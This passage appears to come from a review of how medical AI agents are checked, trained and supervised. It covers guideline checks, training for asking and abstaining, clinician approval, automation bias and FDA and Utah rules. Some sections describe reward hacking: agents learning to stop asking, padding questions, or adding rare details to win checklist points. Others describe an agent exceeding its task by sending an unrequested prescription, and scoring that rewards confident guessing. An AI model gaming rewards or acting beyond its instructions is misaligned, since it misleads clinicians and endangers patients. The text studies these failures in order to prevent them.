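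Differential checks only partly solve the problem. Used without the other extra check, they raised AUROC from 0.914 to 0.930 for the smaller model and from 0.939 to 0.948 for the larger. But they also increased the calibration error, from 0.042 to 0.057 and from 0.055 to 0.084, perhaps because the regression had been fitted to uncorrected scores. The correction is also mild. Even when a competing diagnosis fits equally well at every step, the correction removes only a fifth of the evidence. In the example, the probability of cholecystitis stays at 62% even though pancreatitis fits better overall. A stronger correction would catch more of these errors, but it would also penalise correct diagnoses that resemble other conditions.

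The check will also miss a wrong diagnosis that fits its own guideline very well, because the software makes differential checks only when its confidence is low. The software must also identify the right competing diagnosis, which is much easier in a test with three abdominal diseases than in an emergency department, where the pain might come from the heart. In these tests, the judge was the same model as the agent, so both could misinterpret a finding in the same way.

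Guidelines can conflict when a patient has several illnesses, because most deal with one condition at a time. If the man with atrial fibrillation also had a bleeding ulcer, one guideline would favour a blood thinner and the other would give strong reasons to withhold it. When GLEAN uses three guidelines, it records the lowest score as well as the average, so low confidence could alert the doctor to a conflict, but it would not settle which guideline should prevail. AMIE goes further by reading several guidelines together, and many of its scenarios involved patients with more than one illness. MIRA's cases did not test this. A referee whose report accompanies *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* objected that every case fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates, which left out the patients with multiple or vague complaints who are common in emergency medicine.

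Guidelines can also be flawed or out of date, as Zhang and colleagues warn. Their own collection came from a project to train a medical model in 2023, so it would predate the 2024 European guideline on atrial fibrillation. An agent using an older document based on CHADS2 would withhold its answer over diabetes and stroke, and would still pass the check, even though neither factor now affects the recommendation for this man. AMIE's design makes this easier to fix, because a hospital can replace the documents without retraining the model. The hospital could also substitute World Health Organization guidelines or add a local rule for a drug shortage, but somebody has to keep the collection current.

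Even a current guideline may be wrong for a particular patient. Liévin and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. A checker that treated every departure as an error would push an agent towards behaving like a novice. In the AMIE trial, both the agent and the physicians had to state whether they had deliberately deviated from a guideline, and how. An agent could do the same in practice, so that the doctor can judge the reasons for a departure, as they would for a guess the agent had marked as such.

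Medical guidelines don't cover what a doctor meant by a request. If a doctor wanted only an assessment of a man with atrial fibrillation, but the agent wrote a prescription, a check against the guidelines could confirm that the blood thinner and dose were suitable. Every step would pass, even though the doctor hadn't wanted a prescription.

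## Training the model to ask, abstain and stay within its task

A hospital could try to prevent the unwanted prescription with a standing instruction, such as "ask if a fact is missing, and never prescribe unless told to". Supporters of training doubt this is enough and would rather change the model itself.

They object to prompts mainly because other text easily overrides them. In the LHAW tests, a model asked less than half as many questions when the user was described as a busy executive instead of someone waiting to help. A doctor who adds "just give me the answer" could have the same effect. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, trace the difficulty to how models first learn. Predicting the next piece of text doesn't teach planning or decision-making, and Du and colleagues argue that agents need training designed for those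 skills.

A hospital can rewrite a prompt in a minute, but fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes data, computing power and access to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Someone must repeat the work when a better base model comes out.

### Three ways to train a behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations. Suppose a cardiologist sees that the record of the man with atrial fibrillation has no entry for stroke, and asks him, "Have you ever suddenly lost your speech, or the strength in one arm, even for a few minutes?" Training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write that question at that point in the conversation. It does so by reducing a quantity called the loss:

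loss = −ln p(the cardiologist's question, given the conversation so far)

If the probability p rises from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The model trains on examples of good questions, with no bad ones for comparison.

Preference training shows a model which of two answers people prefer. For example, a clinician compares two answers about the man's CHADS2 score. The first is "He scores 1, so he is not at high risk." The second is "He scores between 1 and 4, because the record has no entry for diabetes or an earlier stroke." The clinician prefers the second, and training makes it more likely relative to the first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on such pairs. An older approach first trains a separate model to predict which answer people will prefer, then uses its predictions as a reward. Similar pairs could teach a model to challenge an illogical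 request.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations because the model conducts a whole consultation and software scores the result. For example, a correct diagnosis might gain 1 point and each question might lose 0.02. If the model makes three attempts, a correct diagnosis after 5 questions scores 0.90, a correct one after 12 scores 0.76, and a wrong one after 3 scores −0.06. The average is 0.53, so training makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely and those in the third less likely. The model may discover a line of questioning that no doctor demonstrated, but it may also exploit a badly designed reward. If each question lost 0.2 points, an immediate wrong guess would score 0 and a correct diagnosis after 6 questions would score −0.2, so the model would learn not to ask.

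### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers already make a mistake of this kind. They start by proving that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, will produce errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A patient's private history is an extreme case because it normally never appears in the text.

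Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about such facts. But most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers compete on these tests, where a model that abstains when unsure will look worse than an equally knowledgeable one that guesses.

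Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and score the answer as follows:

- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With the invented rates of diabetes and stroke from earlier, "not high risk" is 67.5% likely to be right for the man with atrial fibrillation.

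| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering "not high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.25 |

The paper gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula yields 3. At a threshold of 0.9, the model scores higher if it abstains. This is the earlier answer-or-abstain rule, in which a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a handover, now built into the score.

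Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because a model cannot adjust its caution to a penalty that isn't disclosed. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the scoring, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing.

The paper supports its argument with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but it does not train a model under the new scores to test whether it hallucinates less. The scheme also recognises only three outcomes, so it gives no credit for a useful question and penalises a harmless error as heavily as a fatal one. Kalai and colleagues concede that their definition of an error does not cover requests whose meaning depends on something the user left unsaid. The scoring could therefore discourage a model from inventing a stroke history, but it cannot assess how the model interpreted "sort out".

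### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

If right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, training that rewards only correct final answers should harm abstention most. Developers use this kind of training to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight. Any response that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem counted as abstaining, so a clearly marked guess could have counted too.

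To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. Giving one of the models more room to reason made it more accurate, but it abstained no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out.

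The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it abstain less often. This pattern supports Kalai and colleagues' explanation, though a direct test would train the same model twice, once under each scoring rule.

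One result fits that explanation less well. On questions that lacked necessary context, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any right-or-wrong reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations included too few of these questions. A blank entry for stroke is this type of gap, so a developer who wants a model to notice it should include many such records in the training data. Abstention also came close to zero on the benchmark's medical questions, which the researchers took from MediQ.

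A system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that described when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when they varied its reasoning effort, so the 24% figure may not apply to current systems.

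*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a question can be solved but fail to abstain explicitly when it can't, and it proposes a method to correct this. If models already have this information, training them to act on it should be easier than teaching them to detect unsolvable questions from scratch.

### Training a model to ask better questions

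A diagnostic agent needs to learn both when to abstain and how to ask good questions. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) used preference training to improve a model's questions. They considered "good" too vague a target, so their method, ALFA, divides it into six qualities. A question should be clear, focused, answerable by a layperson, medically accurate and relevant to the diagnosis, and it should not lead the patient towards a particular answer. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than "Has anyone in your family been sick?"

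Li and colleagues collected about 17,000 conversations containing follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people describe their health problems and others reply. For a sample of these questions, they used a large language model to write a better and a worse version for each quality, aiming to leave the other qualities unchanged. They used another model to check that each change had worked and discarded the 13.9% of pairs that failed, which left about 80,000 preference pairs. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each quality and merged the copies' parameters into a single model.

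Li and colleagues ran the test on 302 multiple-choice cases in the MediQ consultation simulator. They replaced the part that writes the questions and kept the simulated patient and the part that makes the diagnosis. They used two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the final diagnosis was right.

| Training of the question writer | 3 billion | 8 billion |
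|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Supervised, on people's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Supervised, with improved versions added | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ALFA, with DPO | 87.8% | 88.1% |

The larger model's error rate fell from 27.5% to 11.9%, a relative reduction of 56.6%. Simply imitating people's questions accounts for 12.6 of the 15.6 percentage points. ALFA beat the best supervised version by 2.3 points, or seven cases out of 302, which could be chance. The smaller model gained more from ALFA, at 4 points. Its accuracy fell most, to 81.8%, when the researchers left out the training against leading questions.

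Higher-rated questions did not always lead to better diagnoses. When ALFA used reinforcement learning, an automated judge preferred the trained model's questions to the original model's about 98% of the time, and human experts also strongly favoured them. Yet diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, lower than with ALFA versions whose questions the judge preferred much less often. Li and colleagues explain that the simulated patients could answer only from what the forum users had revealed, so an excellent new question often had no answer. The diagnosing model was also right only 86.8% of the time when it had all the information, which left little room for improvement.

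ALFA teaches a model what to ask, but another part of the simulator controls when it stops asking. The training data comes from a public forum, where the people asking questions may not be doctors and don't follow the structure of a clinical interview.

### Rewarding a whole consultation

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, has trained its medical models on the whole consultation. The model described in *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) learns to question a patient, list possible conditions, choose tests and make a diagnosis. Software scores each stage separately, and a consultation goes on to the next stage of training only if it scores well enough. This keeps the model from learning to diagnose from a poor interview.

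The reward for asking had to discourage padding. If a model earns points for every important fact it uncovers, it can raise its score by asking more and more questions, including ones the patient has already answered. M3's training therefore scores each exchange as well as the whole consultation:

score for an exchange = (γ × R − average R) / standard deviation of R

R is the reward for the whole consultation, and the average and standard deviation come from several attempts at the same case. The factor γ is 1 for a good exchange, about 0.9 for stiff wording and about 0.1 for a repeated question. Suppose a consultation earns 0.8, and the attempts average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A good exchange scores (1 × 0.8 − 0.7)/0.1 = 1, so training encourages it. A repeated question scores (0.1 × 0.8 − 0.7)/0.1 = −6.2, so training strongly discourages it even though the consultation earned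 more than average.

Baichuan-M2 learned from checklists of what a good answer should contain. Once it met the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which increased the risk of hallucination. To counter this, the company trained M3 with a program that splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for evidence. A claim counts against the model if the sources refute it or the evidence is insufficient, and claims central to the answer count more.

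With a simple penalty, the model could have diluted its errors with true but trivial statements, or avoided errors by writing very short answers. M3's training groups claims that mean the same thing, and it applies the penalty in full only when the answer already scores well on its task. If an answer scores 0.95 and a tenth of its weighted claims lack support, its reward falls to about 0.85. An answer that scores 0.70 loses almost none of its reward. This protects the model's early learning but does little to discourage invented claims in poor answers.

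The table shows the effect on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without the fact-checking reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The comparison between the two versions of M3 is the most useful. The fact-checking reward roughly halved unsupported claims and lowered quality by 1.1 points, so the model became more accurate without becoming much less helpful. M3's advantage over GPT-5.2, a general model, is much less impressive because GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims and M3 had trained against an earlier, faster version of the same checking system.

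Dou and colleagues also checked whether M3's false claims matched what the model stored in its parameters. After the fact-checking training, 44.9% did, a higher share than before. They conclude that training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its own knowledge, and that most of the remaining errors are "honest". The first conclusion is plausible, but 44.9% is less than half, so it doesn't support the second.

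The company built ScanBench to test the consultation itself, with 303 cases and a checklist of about 29 facts to uncover in each. M3 scored 74.9 for its questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5, and experienced hospital physicians scored more than 20 points below M3. On questions about danger signs, M3 scored 75.8 and the physicians 40.1. M3 also came first in choosing tests and in the final diagnosis. The checklists favour thoroughness, so a doctor who recognises the illness after eight good questions loses marks for not asking about the remaining facts. The company also designed the benchmark around the same stages it used in training, which gives M3 an advantage over models that weren't trained on this format.

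The fact-checking reward would do little to discourage the model from guessing at the man's missing stroke history. It checks medical knowledge, such as whether a drug suits a condition, against medical literature, which doesn't include this man's history. The program that extracts claims also discards statements that can't be checked outside their original context, so "he has no history of stroke" would probably go unpenalized. To discourage such guesses, a developer would also have to check claims against the patient's record.

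### When medical models do worse than general ones

The strongest evidence against specialised training comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks designed to provoke hallucinations. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Most of the remaining errors (64% to 72%) came from faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing medical knowledge, so training on more medical text would not correct them.

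These figures do not show that medical training made the models worse, because the two groups also differed in age and reasoning training. The medical models in the first version of the study included Meditron and MedAlpaca, which date from 2023 and build on early Llama models. The general models included OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were about two years newer and had special training in reasoning. A fair test would compare one base model before and after medical training.

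ALFA and the two versions of M3 come closer to that test, and in both cases the specialised training helped. ALFA's preference pairs and M3's rewards shape what a model does when it is unsure, whereas adding medical text mainly increases what it knows. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them, which gives developers another reason to be careful about adding medical text.

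Newer comparisons with general models are mixed. On HealthBench's hardest questions, M3 scored 44.4, GPT-5.2 scored 42.0 and AntAngelMed, another medical model, scored 39.6. A large, recent medical model can therefore match a leading general one, but medical training doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.2, so M3 may no longer be ahead.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a wider review of 44 studies published up to April 2025, also found only a modest benefit from specialised training. Training reduced hallucinations by 15% to 25%, while giving the model relevant documents to consult reduced them by 30% to 50%. These ranges are a rough guide at best, because the studies measured hallucination in different ways and Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of them as high quality. The studies also predate M3, whose fact-checking reward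 cut refuted claims by 48%. A hospital can use both methods, since a trained model can still look up a guideline.

### Keeping to what the doctor asked

Questions and factual claims are easier to train than restraint because software can score them without knowing what the doctor wanted. But part of M3's training covers staying on task. In a quarter of its simulated consultations, the patient interrupts with a worried question about how serious the illness is or how to treat it. The model has to answer and then continue the interview rather than abandon it for an early diagnosis.

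For an agent with access to a prescribing system, the training examples would have to include actions. Du and colleagues describe fine-tuning agents on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of whole tasks. Experts can write them, a stronger model can generate them, or the agent can produce them through trial and error. Some methods also learn from failed attempts. In a good trajectory for "sort out whether this man needs a blood thinner", the agent would calculate the score, draft a recommendation and stop. A bad one would follow the same steps but end with the agent sending the prescription. Preference training on such pairs would target the step where the agent exceeds its instructions.

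ALFA and M3 do not test this, because neither gives the model a way to prescribe. Even good results would leave some risk, since training makes an action less likely but not impossible. An agent that has learned to stop at the draft could still send a prescription when a request is worded in a way its training never covered.

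## Requiring a clinician's approval

A hospital can use software outside the model to hold every order until a clinician signs it. An oddly worded request may then produce an unwanted draft, but not a prescription. Supporters of this rule want a clinician to approve every diagnosis and treatment before it reaches the patient, no matter how well the agent asks questions, abstains or follows guidelines.

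Part of their case is that a person may notice errors that nobody thought to check for. An automatic check covers only the errors its developers foresaw. The unwanted prescription would pass a guideline check, but the doctor who had asked only for an assessment would see the mistake at once. For *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals*, Tandon (2026) interviewed twelve clinicians who use AI. One recalled a system that suggested acute kidney failure because of a high blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. The physician looked up the result and found that it came from an earlier hospital stay. The number was in the patient's record, so a simple search for unsupported claims might have missed the error. These interviews can't show how often clinicians catch such errors, because people can only recount the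 ones they noticed.

Supporters also want someone to answer for the decision. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, point out that regulations around the world require a licensed professional to remain responsible for decisions affecting patients' safety. A patient can sue a doctor or complain to a licensing board, but the board can't revoke an agent's licence because agents don't have one.

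Doctors are uneasy about carrying this responsibility alone. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American provider groups have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these tools. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Otherwise, a doctor who signs off could be blamed for an error they had no realistic chance of seeing.

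### How far the agent goes before anyone looks

A clinician's approval can come at different points. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels, from L0 to L3, and even at L3 the agent works under supervision. The last two rows of this table go beyond this scale and come from pilots in Utah.

| Level | What the agent does about the blood thinner | What the clinician does |
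|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explains what a stroke score is | Reads it as background |
| L1: organise information | Lists the man's risk factors and the blank entries | Works out the risk |
| L2: support a decision | Recommends a blood thinner | Decides, and writes any order |
| L3: act under supervision | Drafts the order and queues it | Signs, changes or rejects it |
| Act, with later review | Sends the prescription | Reads it afterwards |
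| Act, with sampled review | Sends the prescription | Reads perhaps one in ten |

Ye and colleagues stress that problems accumulate from level to level. If an agent organising the record writes, without evidence, that a patient has never had a stroke, the error carries over into its recommendation and then into the draft order.

The clinician's work also changes. At L2, the doctor has to choose a drug and a dose to write the order, and may notice while doing so that nobody has mentioned the man's heart valves. At L3, the doctor can approve the order with one click, which saves more time but gives the doctor fewer occasions to think about the case.

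### How g-AMIE hands a case to a physician

Google built a version of its AMIE system around physician approval. The system, called g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed"), interviews the patient but may not give individualized medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation tailored to them, including tests, referrals and changes in lifestyle. The interview has three phases:

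1. **Intake.** The agent asks about the main complaint, the patient's history and their medicines. Before each reply it updates a summary of the case, which it uses to decide whether to keep asking.
2. **Testing the possibilities.** It drafts a differential diagnosis and asks questions that could separate the conditions on the list, revising the list at every turn. It moves on when it is confident enough or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
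3. **Conclusion.** It summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections and remaining questions, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

The agent's prompt prohibits giving advice, but Vedadi and colleagues concluded that "instruction-following alone is an insufficient safeguard". Worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may give them one. A second agent therefore screens every message before the patient sees it. If it finds individualized advice, it rewrites the message, making up to three attempts per turn. This agent also follows a prompt, but its only job is to check for advice, and its prompt includes a detailed definition with many examples. The researchers refined it using conversations that medical students had labelled.

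After the interview, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a conventional medical note with four parts (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). It writes the parts in that order so that it records the facts before drawing conclusions from them. It then drafts a message to the patient.

A physician then opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. They can edit any part of the note and the draft, then either authorise the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The software sends no diagnosis or plan without the physician's approval. The physician can review the case whenever they have time, which distinguishes g-AMIE from systems that need live supervision. Vedadi and colleagues describe one such system, Mo, in which a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

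### When physicians edited the agent's work

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios, with trained actors playing the patients by text chat. The actors repeated each scenario with an early-career physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who conducted the interviews, and another group of physicians rated the results.

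| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the patient message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The first row needs careful reading because information and advice are hard to tell apart. Raters found definite advice in none of g-AMIE's consultations, 15% of the physicians' and 5% of the other clinicians'. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help. Only one rater judged each consultation, and when three raters labelled earlier conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time. The physicians' low score is probably due partly to habit, since they normally tell patients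 what they think.

Another language model scored the diagnoses against the known answers. Before review, g-AMIE's diagnoses scored better than those of the human interviewers. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and made no difference to their quality in the other 43. By contrast, edits tended to improve the diagnoses of both human groups.

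Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression towards the mean, because work that starts out very good has more room to get worse. They also note that the reviewers had no special training and could not question the patient directly. Some edits corrected details or made the advice on seeking urgent care safer, which a rating of the diagnosis would not capture. In one case, g-AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misstated details, perhaps because the transcript was beside the note. Even so, the independent raters thought that 43.3% of g-AMIE's patient messages had not received the right edits.

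Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but the long notes made the work mentally tiring. The researchers warn that the trial did not reproduce any real system of supervision and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The trial's strongest evidence is that an agent can collect a history and leave the diagnosis to a physician. However, the physician's approval doesn't necessarily make the diagnosis more accurate.

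### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), reports on AMIE's use with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

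A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient might harm themselves or others, was very distressed by the conversation, or asked to end it, or if AMIE might cause clinical harm. This was never necessary, but on three occasions the physician spoke to the patient to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, or to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

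None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Having a physician watch each conversation would save little labour in ordinary practice, so the result supports a cautious first trial more than a permanent arrangement.

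Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, researchers determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

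The clinicians could read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on a clinician's judgement. If AMIE's suggestions influenced that judgement, they would have raised AMIE's measured accuracy. But many clinicians may not have read them. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported having no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. A rule requiring approval would have to give clinicians time to read this material, or they would be approving something they had not checked.

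### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Clinicians who read an agent's work can still miss its mistakes because of automation bias. Several experiments have measured this bias by giving clinicians advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong.

The 14-point fall in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who saw only correct suggestions, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the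 trial doesn't measure how physicians given faulty suggestions compare with physicians given none.

Before their experiment with hidden scores, Jabbour and colleagues made that second comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one, such as a model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3. Adding image-based explanations of the model's reasoning did not significantly reduce the harm, although they could have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong features.

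Experience makes clinicians less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but they still often do. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified only 20% correctly when it was wrong. All of them were specialists doing everyday work, so a lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

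A reviewer may also spoil answers that were right. Let a be the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. The error rate after review is:

a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × s

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 21.5%. If the agent is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewer raises it to about 7.8%. Review reduces errors only if the agent's error rate is greater than s/(c + s), where c is the share of errors corrected and s is the share of right answers spoiled. That threshold is about 11% here. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same physicians could improve other clinicians' diagnoses and worsen g-AMIE's. The formula weights all errors equally,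 so it misses the benefit to patients when a reviewer introduces several harmless errors but stops one fatal prescription.

One way to reduce automation bias is to reverse the roles, so that the clinician decides and the AI reviews. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried this with a tool called AI Consult, built on an OpenAI model. As the clinician fills in the record, the tool checks it in the background and shows green for no concern, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one, but the clinician makes the final decision.

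*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no significant difference in how many patients reported feeling better. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together as a quality improvement project, and managers actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool.

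The Penda result is good evidence that a clinician and a model can do better together, but it does not show that clinicians catch a model's errors. It does suggest a safer order of work for important decisions. The doctor could record whether the man needs a blood thinner before opening the agent's recommendation, and then look into any disagreement. However, the doctor would then have to do the thinking the agent was meant to save.

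### What American rules ask for

The FDA does not require a doctor to approve each output of an AI system. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. One of the conditions, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. This gives developers a strong reason to keep a clinician in charge and to show the software's sources.

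In January, the FDA published its current interpretation of the law, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency still reads the law's exemption as covering software that offers several options, but will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate". The guidance does not define how developers should judge that. According to the National Law Review, the agency also stopped treating support for time-critical decisions as automatically making software a device. Its policies for software aimed at patients still apply.

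An agent that recommends a blood thinner to the doctor and shows the score behind it might therefore not be regulated as a device, whereas one that sends the prescription itself goes well beyond supporting the doctor's decision. The legal test concerns whether the clinician *can* review the reasoning, but the experiments on automation bias show how often people who can review it still accept a wrong answer. A single recommendation may make this worse, because the doctor doesn't have to choose between options. In an emergency, the doctor may not have time to review the reasoning at all.

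In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the class of models that includes language models. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to rate each device's risk by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting alone, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency is also considering an assessment modelled on how clinicians are trained and credentialed. It would start with tests of knowledge and safety, followed by evidence from real or realistic cases.

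The paper creates no new requirements, though the FDA intends to turn the responses into formal guidance, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### The case for letting the agent act alone

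Opponents of universal approval argue that it delays care because patients must wait for the scarcest staff in medicine. Somebody who runs out of blood pressure tablets may go without them until a doctor has time to sign a routine renewal. Utah is testing whether an agent could handle these renewals under a legal "sandbox", which lets the state suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time.

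In the first medical pilot, an agent from the company Doctronic checks a patient's existing prescription, asks about side effects and other changes, and recommends whether to renew it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the company charges $4 per renewal and that state officials hoped for lower costs and fewer missed medicines. The agent may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. These limits remove much of the ambiguity in a request like "sort out the blood thinner".

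Physicians have been reviewing the system's renewals, although early reports described it as working without them. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The agreement allows for two later phases. In the first, physicians would review renewals soon after the agent issued them, and in the second they would review only a random sample. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal in October.

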